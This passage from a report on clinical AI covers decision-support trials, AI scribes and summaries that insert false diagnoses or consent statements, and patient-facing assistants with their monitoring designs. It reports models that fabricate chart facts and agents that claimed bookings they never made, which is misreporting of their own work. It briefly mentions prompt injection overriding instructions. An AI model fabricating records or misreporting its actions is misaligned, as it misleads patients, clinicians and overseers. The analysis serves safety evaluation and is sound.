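Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

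Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians used AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One busy clinic, for example, had 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of the others. Neither comparison was conclusive, and the plausible range for the adjusted difference ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

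The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 percent. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error and AI Consult again reduced those errors by 13 percent, failures would fall only from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes a difference in outcomes hard to find. The team estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients.

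The effect may also have been smaller because some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept what they had learned, and because this time nobody pushed clinicians to follow the warnings. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified 72 percent of the time. Since that is far more than the 23 percent who ignored the advice, many of these clinicians must have followed only part of a warning.

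The panel did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

### What each arrangement misses

A doctor who trusts the AI too much may send a drafted message without correcting its mistakes. At Penda, the AI warns clinicians about their own mistakes, which go uncorrected if they trust it too little and ignore the warnings. Training doctors to be more skeptical might therefore improve their review of drafts, but the same training could do harm at Penda, which had to persuade its clinicians to take good advice.

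The arrangements also fail differently when the model misses something. If a drafted reply doesn't mention a possible clot, the doctor may not consider a diagnosis they otherwise would have. If AI Consult misses the same clot, the clinician has at least examined the patient and made a plan without its help. In three of Penda's safety reports, including one about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool failed to suggest a safer course but did not make the original plan worse.

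Penda's arrangement is still open to automation bias. The panel judged 4 percent of the red alerts it reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician used to following red alerts may follow those too. A green check mark can also lead a clinician to stop thinking too soon. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. For laboratory tests, errors were about equally common after red, yellow and green, so the colors were no guide to them.

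AI Consult also depends on what the clinician notices and writes down. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. But the model can't hear a heartbeat, so if Njeri had not listened to the infant's chest, or had left the sound out of the notes, AI Consult would have had nothing to base a warning on.

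## AI notes and summaries that put false facts in the record

AI tools now draft many of the notes and summaries in patients' charts. A mistake in a chart can mislead every clinician who later opens it, whereas a bad reply to a patient's message usually misleads one person. Chart mistakes can also cause errors in the software that searches charts for people to screen, remind or bill, and they are often hard to remove.

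### From the exam room to the chart

TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* describes how Abridge, a widely used ambient scribe, records and transcribes a visit, drafts a note, and puts it in the electronic health record. Other tools summarize the letters hospitals send to a practice. In an invented example, a patient tells her doctor that her mother has diabetes and that she herself stopped taking her blood pressure pill in March.

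1. A phone or computer records the conversation. It may miss a remark from across the room.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. It can confuse two drugs with similar names, or credit the doctor with the patient's words. With a letter, the software reads a scan instead, and a faint page may give it almost nothing to work with.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note. It may leave out the pill she stopped, or write that she has diabetes.
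4. A clinician checks the note and signs it. For letters, an administrator often does this.
5. Someone accepts the codes that the software suggests. Each code stands for one diagnosis on a standard list. The code for diabetes has no room for "her mother" or "possibly", so a vague sentence can become a definite diagnosis.
6. Other software acts on the code, for example by adding her to the list for diabetic eye screening.

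A careful reader might doubt the sentence in step 3, but the screening software in step 6 never receives that sentence. The next AI summary may also draw on the chart and repeat the false diagnosis in a referral letter. The hospital may then mention diabetes in its reply, which would look to the practice like independent confirmation.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported how the man traced the mistake to a summary by a tool called Annie. Its maker, the British company Anima Health, sells software that helps general practices process incoming documents.

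The summary entered the patient's record around the time he went to a hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and a type 2 diabetes diagnosis late the previous year, and it listed drugs and doses. The patient said none of this was true, and other medical records that Nolan reviewed supported him. The original document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

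That address looks like filler from a sample letter. Perhaps the model received a blank or unreadable scan and wrote a typical hospital letter instead of reporting that it had nothing to summarize. This is only a guess, because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions and the official explanation concerned the staff rather than the model.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), gave that explanation. He said that Annie only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. A medical summariser, a staff member who condenses letters for the record, spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called it a one-off human error.

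If this account is right, the weak point was software that let someone file a draft after a reviewer had found it false. Automation bias was not the problem, since the reviewer noticed the error. A safer design would lock the AI's version as soon as the reviewer began to change it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems fair, because a reviewer who has to rewrite a summary from scratch has more chances to make a mistake than one who only has to approve it.

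A month earlier, Anima had made public safety claims about a different product. Its *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) covers ambient voice technology, which listens to visits, and is not evidence about the quality of Annie's summaries of letters.

The practice found out largely by luck. The man already had a blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. He then requested his full record and found the entry. Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the screening invitation. The timing fits, but nobody has published the steps in between.

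The harm was small this time, but the same entry listed heart disease and drugs he had never taken, and an emergency doctor might have relied on it. It's hard to know whether the case was a one-off, because a false entry that triggers no letter may stay in a chart for years without the patient or the practice noticing.

### Error rates per sentence, per note and per product

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes against the transcripts. The clinicians found fabrications in 1.47 percent of those sentences. The notes also wrongly left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the conversations.

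An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that standard, 84 fabrications (44 percent) and 286 omissions (17 percent) were major, so omissions were still the larger problem. The omission rate also looks lower than it should because its denominator includes greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note.

A rate per sentence sounds much better than the same rate per note. A note of 30 sentences with a 1.47 percent fabrication rate would contain 0.44 fabrications on average. If the errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one would be:

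1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36 percent

For major fabrications alone, the same calculation gives about 18 percent. Real errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower both figures. The rates are also averages across 18 versions of the system, and the later refined versions made fewer major errors. The researchers worked at Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, so they had unusually good access to the system but also an interest in a good result.

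A test in Ontario covered more products but far fewer notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 companies to sell scribes to doctors and other health professionals. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The companies returned the notes their products generated, and medical professionals who checked them found at least one mistake from each of the 20 approved products.

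The audit counted products rather than notes, so a product with one fabrication counted the same as one with ten. But testing 20 products on two recordings produced 40 notes, which is enough to work out a range.

| Type of error | Products with the error | Implied share of the 40 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 | 23–45% |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 | 30–60% |
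| Missing key details about mental health | 17 of 20 | 58% |

The last figure is exact because the Auditor General of Ontario also reported that six products missed such details in both recordings. Those six produced two faulty notes each and another 11 products produced one each, for a total of 23.

Some of the fabrications could affect care. Notes reported "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Others added blood tests or a therapy referral that the doctor had never mentioned. The evaluators did not grade severity, so a harmless extra test counts the same as a missed psychiatric problem.

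These numbers are not enough to predict how often a scribe makes mistakes in a normal clinic, because the test used only two recordings. One drug name that is easy to mishear could account for all 12 products that got a drug wrong. The results may also make the products look more accurate than they are. Companies ran the recordings on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result.

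Some physicians objected that the test ignored the review a doctor is supposed to give each note. The evaluators did see drafts, and doctors would have corrected some of the mistakes, but a buyer still needs to know how much correcting a product requires. Supply Ontario assigned accuracy only 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage, compared with 159 for a company's presence in Ontario. A product could score zero for accuracy and still qualify, and the approved products averaged 12 out of 20.

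A publicly funded study of AI scribes in primary care may produce better numbers from ordinary visits. The University of Oxford lists its budget as about £904,000 and its start date as May 2026.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The error rate a company reports for its own product can be even harder to interpret. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company after investigators concluded that its advertised rates were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals.

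Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. It agreed to explain what any such rate means and how it calculated the rate, or to have an independent auditor check it. It also agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support a claim of less than 1 error per 100,000 with 95 percent confidence. If its reviewers noticed only half of the severe errors, it would need to check 600,000. The unit also matters, because one error per 100,000 sentences would mean about one error per 3,300 summaries if each summary had 30 sentences. A hospital that read the rate as a rate per summary would underestimate the number of errors by a factor of 30.

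The settlement dealt with advertising, so it didn't establish how often the product was wrong. The list of things to ask a vendor is probably its most useful part for other hospitals. An error rate means little without the unit, the definition of "severe", and the number of outputs checked.

### Notes that record consent at Sharp HealthCare

Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, began using Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo visited one of its clinics that July and later read in the notes that he had been told about the recording and had consented to it. He says neither happened. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the proposed class action that followed. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

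According to the complaint, Abridge inserted the consent statements automatically. If so, the most likely cause is template text that appeared whether or not the doctor had asked for consent, rather than a language model inventing a conversation. The doctor was in the room and knows whether the question came up, so this error should be easier to catch than almost any other. But standard wording at the end of a note is also the part a busy doctor is most likely to skip.

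A better system would leave the consent statement out of the note until the clinician recorded the patient's answer. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent. The script helps only if the clinician reads it aloud, and adding the consent statement regardless hides the cases in which the clinician didn't. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* lists other steps that Saucedo's lawyers say were missing, including notices before the visit and a visible or audible sign of recording.

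These remain allegations. Sharp declined to comment on the suit, de Marco reports, but the complaint says the clinic apologized to Saucedo and acknowledged the recording. Saucedo sued in late November 2025, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review). The case was still open when patients sued two other California systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in April 2026. In May, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) listed Saucedo's case among the suits companies should follow and reported no ruling or settlement.

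Early court decisions about other AI recording tools have differed. Farley and Saladrigas describe a federal court in California that let a claim under the state's privacy law proceed against a company whose AI analyzed customer calls. A federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, because federal wiretap law exempts a communication provider's ordinary business. Saucedo's suit relies on California law, so the California decision is probably the closer guide. Neither case involved a medical note that recorded false consent, a claim made in both Saucedo's suit and another California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*.

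Patients have since filed similar suits elsewhere. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported one in Pennsylvania in November. The same month, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) reported that parents had sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, accusing it of letting Abridge use recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the claims.

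### Linking each sentence to its source

Some tools let a reviewer click a sentence in a note and see the part of the transcript that supports it. This should work well against plain fabrications. In the Ontario test, "no masses found" would have had nothing to link to, so software could have flagged it before a doctor read the note.

Links help less with the other two errors in that test. The missing mental health details would have left no sentence to click on. Finding them requires a checker that starts from the transcript, and the one Fox and colleagues tried still missed most of the incomplete notes. A link helps catch a wrong drug only if the transcript is right. If the speech recognition got the drug's name wrong, the note will match the transcript, and a reviewer can find the mistake only by checking the audio.

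Links can also make a mistake more convincing, as citations seemed to in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. A link from a new summary to an older AI summary would be particularly misleading, so the software should link only to the original letter or recording.

The audio may be deleted before it can help. Sharp allegedly told Saucedo that Abridge kept recordings for about 30 days. On that schedule, the recording of his July visit would have been deleted months before he sued, unless someone preserved it. Deleting audio quickly protects patients' privacy, but it also destroys the best evidence of what they said. Patients may not be able to get the audio even while it exists. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a 2026 ruling in which a Washington State judge compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes and treated it as administrative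 material.

### Confirming codes and marking AI text

According to Noble, Annie already had a rule against automatic coding, because a person had to accept its suggestions. The London case suggests one approval for a whole document is too weak a check. The software could instead require the reviewer to confirm each new long-term diagnosis separately, next to the sentence in the letter that supports it. A summariser who had just deleted "type 2 diabetes" would then have had a second chance to catch that diagnosis.

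Fixed rules could also have stopped this entry. Ordinary code can check whether a hospital exists, or whether a patient whose record lists many diabetes drugs was ever prescribed one. These rules would miss a false diagnosis in a letter from a real hospital, but they cost little and don't depend on a person noticing the error.

Confirming each diagnosis takes time and works against one of the reasons hospitals buy scribes. In Abridge's (2025) announcement of its work with Sharp, the hospital doctor Brian Lichtenstein said the tool picks up conditions that clinicians treat but might not have written down. This is a benefit, since doctors' own notes have omissions too. But records also help determine what clinicians are paid, so a hospital may have less financial reason to look for a condition the scribe wrongly added than for one the scribe missed.

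A general sign-off is easier to add. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note, and recommended that it do so. Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this was feasible. Judging by the simulation with drafted messages, a sign-off alone wouldn't make doctors read more carefully, but it would show who accepted the note and when.

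Marking AI text clearly helped in one case. The London patient could trace his diagnosis to an AI tool because the entry carried the words "generated by Annie AI". Without that label, he and the practice might have assumed that a hospital doctor had made a mistake or mixed up two patients. But the label didn't prevent the screening invitation. To do that, it would have to stay attached to the diagnosis code, so that screening software could hold back an invitation until someone had confirmed the diagnosis.

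### Correcting the copies

Deleting a false entry from a practice's record doesn't remove any copies elsewhere. In the London case, the practice would also need to check that the screening program had removed the man from its list, and that no referral letter to a hospital had included the diagnosis. Staff can do this reliably only if the software tracks where each entry went.

A hospital that finds an error in an AI-generated note may be unable to correct every copy. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a 2024 privacy breach at a hospital where a former staff member had used an unapproved AI transcription tool. The tool recorded a discussion of patients at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Even if the hospital had found an error in those notes the next day, it could not have corrected the copies in former employees' inboxes.

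Besides damages, the Sharp lawsuit seeks corrections to records on a much larger scale, estimating that more than 100,000 patients may have been recorded. A search could find every note with the standard consent wording, but some of those patients probably did consent, so removing the wording from every chart would erase true entries along with false ones. Most of the recordings would be gone, so correcting the notes one at a time would mean asking doctors and patients to remember a brief exchange from months earlier.

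## Patient-facing assistants at Hinge Health and Hippocratic AI

A patient who talks to an AI assistant gets each reply immediately, whereas a doctor can correct an AI-written note before signing it. Hinge Health, which treats joint and muscle pain online, puts ordinary code in front of its assistant's model to take over when a conversation becomes dangerous. Hippocratic AI, whose agents phone patients for hospitals and health plans, supplements its main model with about 30 others that check drugs, test results and signs of an emergency. Nearly all the evidence on how well these designs work comes from the companies themselves.

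### A question about salt

Rashi Agrawal, who leads AI and machine learning at Hinge Health, explained the company's approach in a talk published as AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026). She began with the case of a healthy 60-year-old man who asked another company's AI assistant how to cut down on salt. It suggested sodium bromide as a substitute. He used it for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning. According to BMJ (2025), the assistant was ChatGPT, and it suggested bromide again when his doctors repeated the question.

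This is a hard case for guardrails because the man's message contained nothing alarming. Software that screens patients' messages for emergencies would not have flagged it. The answer was dangerous, and the symptoms appeared much later.

### A message's path through Hinge Health's system

Suppose a Hinge Health member sends the same question.

1. Software removes protected health information before the message enters the company's data store. Engineers who later open a dashboard see data that never included it. The alternative is to store everything and hide the sensitive parts on screen, which fails if even one screen is set up wrongly.
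2. If the request involves the member's own data, code checks the member's identity.
3. Fixed rules look for emergencies. If the member mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an acute medical emergency, code directs them to 911 or to 988, the US crisis line, and the model never sees the message. Code can also bring in a clinician.
4. Code sends the message to the right part of the system, such as clinical questions, exercise advice or technical support. A model can help to classify messages, but the high-stakes ones follow a fixed route.
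5. The model writes a reply. Most messages get this far.
6. Other language models, called judges, score live conversations for clinical accuracy, safety, missed escalations and other qualities. Agrawal suggested having 30 to 40 of them. Members can rate each reply, and staff read a random sample of conversations plus every high-stakes one.

The salt question would pass the emergency rules and reach the model. If the model recommended bromide, a judge might flag the reply, but the judges Agrawal described score conversations and don't hold replies back. To stop the advice in time, a team would need another check between steps 5 and 6. A second model could read each draft, or a fixed rule could block any reply that recommends swallowing a substance that isn't on an approved list. Either would slow the assistant down and block some good answers.

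Late detection would still be useful here, since the man took bromide for months. But staff could warn him only if they could identify him, which is harder once software has removed his identifying details from the stored conversation. The company would need a secure way to trace a flagged conversation back to the member, and Agrawal did not describe one.

She also did not explain how the system detects emergencies. Code can guarantee what happens once the system has recognized an emergency, but recognizing one is harder. A list of phrases misses paraphrases, as the escalation controller built by Zheng and colleagues did. A language model can recognize more wordings but will sometimes get them wrong. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on Hippocratic AI's system, gives an example that no sensible list of emergency phrases would include. A heart failure patient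 says "my shoes do not fit". The patient's ankles may be swollen, which can mean that the heart is getting worse.

### Why instructions in a prompt are not enough

Agrawal's advice was "Don't prompt what you can code," even though it would be simpler to write "always send emergencies to 911" in the prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave. One reason is prompt injection, in which someone writes a message that gets the model to disregard its instructions. OpenAI publishes a ranking of whose instructions its models should follow, with the developer above the user. Agrawal argued that a single successful injection can override everything above the user. AI Engineer points out in its notes on the talk that the ranking doesn't establish this, but the ranking doesn't enforce its own order either.

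Models also fail to follow instructions when nobody is attacking them. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with questions from real patients. Seventy-three people having skin cancer surgery practiced a 14-step wound care routine on a mock wound. They wore a smartwatch with a voice assistant that could not see them and that a researcher secretly operated. They asked 171 questions, 160 of which needed an answer. About 42 percent of those 160 depended on something the written procedure could not settle, such as what the patient was holding when asking, "Is this the tape?"

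The researchers then gave the 171 questions to seven language models. When the models had only the conversation so far, an average of 68 percent of their answers contained an error. Adding the full procedure and a four-page care handout reduced this to 55 percent. But the procedure also caused the models to mention a later step more often before the patient had finished the current one. It introduced this problem in 35 answers and removed it from only 7.

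Finally, the researchers told six models, three of them newer, to avoid the mistakes found earlier. The instructions said not to assume anything about the patient that the conversation had not established, to offer a description or ask a question instead, and not to move on too early. The models still made errors in 47.5 percent of responses on average. The best combination of model and background information made errors on 48 of the 171 questions, or 28.1 percent.

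The result is good evidence that naming a mistake in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent it, but these rates don't predict how often a current product would harm someone. Many of the errors were minor, such as telling a patient to throw away some gauze and then adding the next step. GPT-4o graded most of the answers and agreed with the human graders about 84 percent of the time. Stronger models have also come out since.

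Software could enforce some of the prompt's instructions. If it gave the model one step at a time and released the next only after the patient confirmed the previous one, the model would be less likely to give steps too early. Clinicians could also write answers to common questions in advance. When asked about the tape, which they couldn't see, the study's medical experts described what it looks like so that the patient could check, rather than confirming it themselves. They used this kind of answer for 36 of the 171 questions.

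### Who can hold a launch

Some problems are still unsolved when a product is due to ship. Agrawal described a launch five days away with one issue unresolved. The clinical team sees a risk to members and wants to delay the launch, while the engineers want to keep the date. The legal team worries about regulators, the compliance team about audits, and the product team about whether members will use a flawed feature.

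Agrawal's rules set the severity of a problem by its worst plausible outcome, so possible serious harm in 0.1 percent of cases outranks a small annoyance for everyone. None of the five teams has a veto. The company can fix the problem, delay the launch, or accept the risk with an explicit sign-off, but it can't lower the severity just because nobody has time to fix the problem. When the team is unsure about a problem, it holds the launch if the problem involves safety and ships if it is cosmetic.

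The rules don't specify who must sign off, though the value of the sign-off depends on who gives it. A clinician who isn't responsible for the launch date would be a better choice than the manager who is.

Another of the rules is risky for health care. Agrawal argued that a behavior should not block a new feature if members have lived with it for weeks or months without complaints or concern from leadership. This keeps standards consistent, but patients rarely complain about an error they haven't noticed. The man who took bromide, for example, had no complaint for the first few weeks. A company that followed this rule could decide that a dangerous behavior is acceptable only because no one has discovered the danger.

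The decision also depends on the judges' scores, which can be wrong. In Agrawal's example, an assistant tells a member that up to 400 mg of caffeine a day is fine for most adults, but that the limit is lower for people who are pregnant or take certain drugs. A judge flags this as a fabrication because the assistant never asked about pregnancy. The reply is sound, so the team should fix the judge. If the assistant had approved 1,000 mg, the flag would have been correct. A person has to tell these cases apart, and Agrawal considers the number of people available to read conversations the main limit on monitoring.

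### How Polaris checks itself during a call

Hippocratic AI relies more on models to check other models. Its system, Polaris, handles calls the company describes as non-diagnostic, such as check-ins with heart failure patients after they leave the hospital. Suppose a patient with kidney disease mentions taking ibuprofen for a sore knee.

1. Speech recognition turns the remark into text.
2. The specialist models read it. The medication specialist notices a drug that people with this stage of kidney disease should avoid. The laboratory specialist can retrieve recent kidney results, and the escalation specialist considers whether a person should take over.
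3. Ordinary code collects their findings in a fixed format and turns them into short tasks, such as asking how much ibuprofen the patient takes.
4. The code adds these tasks to the main model's prompt, and the main model replies.

Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues write the update after each turn as:

Sₜ₊₁ = Update(Sₜ, O₂, …, Oₙ)

Here S is the state of the call, and O₂ to Oₙ are the specialists' outputs. The main model, number 1, bases its reply on the new state and the conversation so far.

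Because the specialists are separate, the company can update one, such as the drug specialist, without retraining the rest. But specialists can raise false alarms or give the main model conflicting tasks. Some work in the background to avoid a pause in the call, so their findings may arrive after the main model has said something wrong. The main model must also follow the tasks, which it receives as text in a prompt. Relying on prompt text has the weakness that Bali and colleagues found, although Hippocratic AI trains its model specifically to follow such tasks.

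The agent's actions are more tightly controlled. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes code that checks each tool call before and after it runs. When the agent books a visit, a checker can look for the booking in the scheduling system and correct a mismatch during the call. This addresses a failure in PatientAgentBench, where weak models reported bookings they had never made.

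The company's figures suggest that the specialists make a very large difference:

| Task | Error rate, GPT-4o | Error rate, main model alone | Error rate, full Polaris 4 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o is an old model, so the last two columns are more useful to compare. To cut escalation errors from 7.4 to 0.07 percent, the added checks would have to fix about 99 percent of the main model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested AI checkers on drafted messages, and the best one caught 58 percent of the errors. Polaris has the advantage of narrow tasks and specially trained checkers, but the gap between 58 and 99 percent is large enough to warrant an independent test.

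The newest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, came out in November 2026. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it has 30 supervising models and 142 monitors. The system also logs each planning decision beside the transcript, so a hospital's medical director can see which risks the model flagged and which it put off.

### 307,000 calls from clinicians playing patients

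Hippocratic AI had clinicians play patients before it let its agents call real patients on their own. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), a preprint, covers about 307,000 of these test calls, made by 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians. The clinicians flagged anything that seemed wrong. The company's nurses then reviewed the flags and graded the possible harm, and physicians decided the difficult cases.

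Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues give these results for each version, along with figures for human clinicians:

| | Correct advice | Wrong, no harm | Minor harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1 | 93.23% | 4.55% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2 | 98.75% | 1.02% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 3 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 4 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
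| Human clinicians | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The harm columns show potential harm, since no real patient acted on the advice in the test calls. The Polaris 4 figures come from calls that reached patients.

The company's publications don't fully agree. The preprint gives Polaris 1 a score of 96.79 percent, with severe errors in 0.06 percent of calls, which would mean severe errors became more common in version 2 before disappearing. Elsewhere in their paper, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues put the final tested version at 99.58 percent instead of 99.38. All the figures show a large improvement, but a hospital should ask which calls each one covers.

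A severe harm rate of 0.00 percent also has a margin of error. The reported range of 99.53 to 99.63 percent around the 99.58 percent figure implies roughly 64,000 calls with that version. By the rule of three, no severe errors in 64,000 calls is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, about 470 of the more than 10 million real patient calls Hippocratic AI reports would contain a severe error. The real number may well be zero, but a test of this size could not confirm it.

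Test calls with people acting as patients also leave some things untested. An error counted only if the clinician noticed it, and a nurse busy playing a patient may miss a slightly wrong dose. Clinicians also know which symptoms matter and tend to mention them, while a real patient may leave them out and complain only about their shoes. When the company collected training data, it did have actors mispronounce drug names and give confusing answers, which helps. But because the people playing patients aren't actually ill, these tests can't show what happens to a patient whom the agent wrongly reassures.

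Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors start with a misheard word, such as when software hears the Spanish "sí" as the letter C. They cite a study in which a commercial speech recognition system had a word error rate of 86 percent on patients' remarks of fewer than five words, compared with 37 percent on long ones. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" often matter most in a safety check. Hippocratic AI now tests about 300 pairs of easily confused drug names, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

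### Results with real patients

By 2025, more than 95 percent of patient calls ran on "auto-pilot", according to the company's summary of its tests, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025). Most published results from real calls are about whether patients took part and liked the agent.

At WellSpan Health, a system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent held nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months and came to handle more than half of the primary care appointments scheduled by phone. In a program to prepare 1,627 patients for a colonoscopy, 31 percent completed the conversation. The average rating was 8.65 out of 10, but only 460 patients gave a rating, and those who hung up early probably liked the agent less.

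Other programs reported similar measures, none of which shows whether the agent's advice was safe. In a kidney care program with 5,590 older adults, the share of calls completed rose from 46 to 62 percent after a welcome call from the agent. In a colorectal cancer screening campaign, 18.2 percent of Spanish speakers agreed to a home test, compared with 7.1 percent of English speakers.

The company had people check every field of the forms its agents filled in on a random 2.5 percent of live calls, and they corrected fewer than 0.2 percent of the fields. Pennic reports that clinicians reviewed 2,778 live calls and that misheard drugs or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls with the newest speech recognition, or from about 33 to about 6 in a sample that size. Reviews like these detect errors during a call but don't track what happens to the patient afterward.

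Hippocratic AI's chief executive also described a use in hospice care where the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed, according to the notes for the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast episode *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*.

Google tested a patient-facing chatbot more cautiously. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation and could stop it. They never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, although in up to six conversations they stepped in with a correction or extra information. Nobody compared the chatbot with clinicians taking the same histories, and with only 98 patients, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be about 3 percent.

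### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Any system that escalates messages needs a threshold for how likely an emergency must be. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, 100 of which describe emergencies, and each escalation takes a nurse ten minutes. A narrow rule catches 70 percent of the emergencies and wrongly escalates 0.1 percent of the other messages, while a broad rule catches 95 percent but wrongly escalates 3 percent.

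| Design | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 70 | 30 | 100 | 28 |
| Broad rule | 95 | 5 | 2,997 | 515 |
| Broad rule, then follow-up questions | 93 | 7 | 300 | 66 |

The broad rule catches 25 more emergencies than the narrow one and takes about 19 extra nurse hours for each. That seems well worth it for a heart attack. But only 3 percent of the broad rule's escalations are real emergencies. If nurses get used to false alarms and dismiss more than about 26 percent of the real emergencies, the broad rule catches fewer than the narrow one would with fully attentive nurses.

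In the last row, the assistant asks follow-up questions before it calls a nurse. If the questions rule out 90 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 2 percent of the emergencies, this keeps most of the benefit and takes about an eighth of the nurse time. Hippocratic AI says Polaris does something similar, asking clinical questions to decide whether it can safely continue or should transfer the call. The approach suits a vague complaint of dizziness better than a statement about suicide, where a wrong answer to a follow-up question could be fatal.

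Between June and August 2025, as Hippocratic AI moved from Polaris 3 to Polaris 4, the share of calls its agents escalated, including those a person had to review within 24 hours, fell from 3.40 to 0.77 percent. Immediate transfers fell from 1.22 to 0.26 percent. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. The company reports that escalation errors also fell, from 0.32 to 0.07 percent, and that none of the remaining errors could have caused harm.

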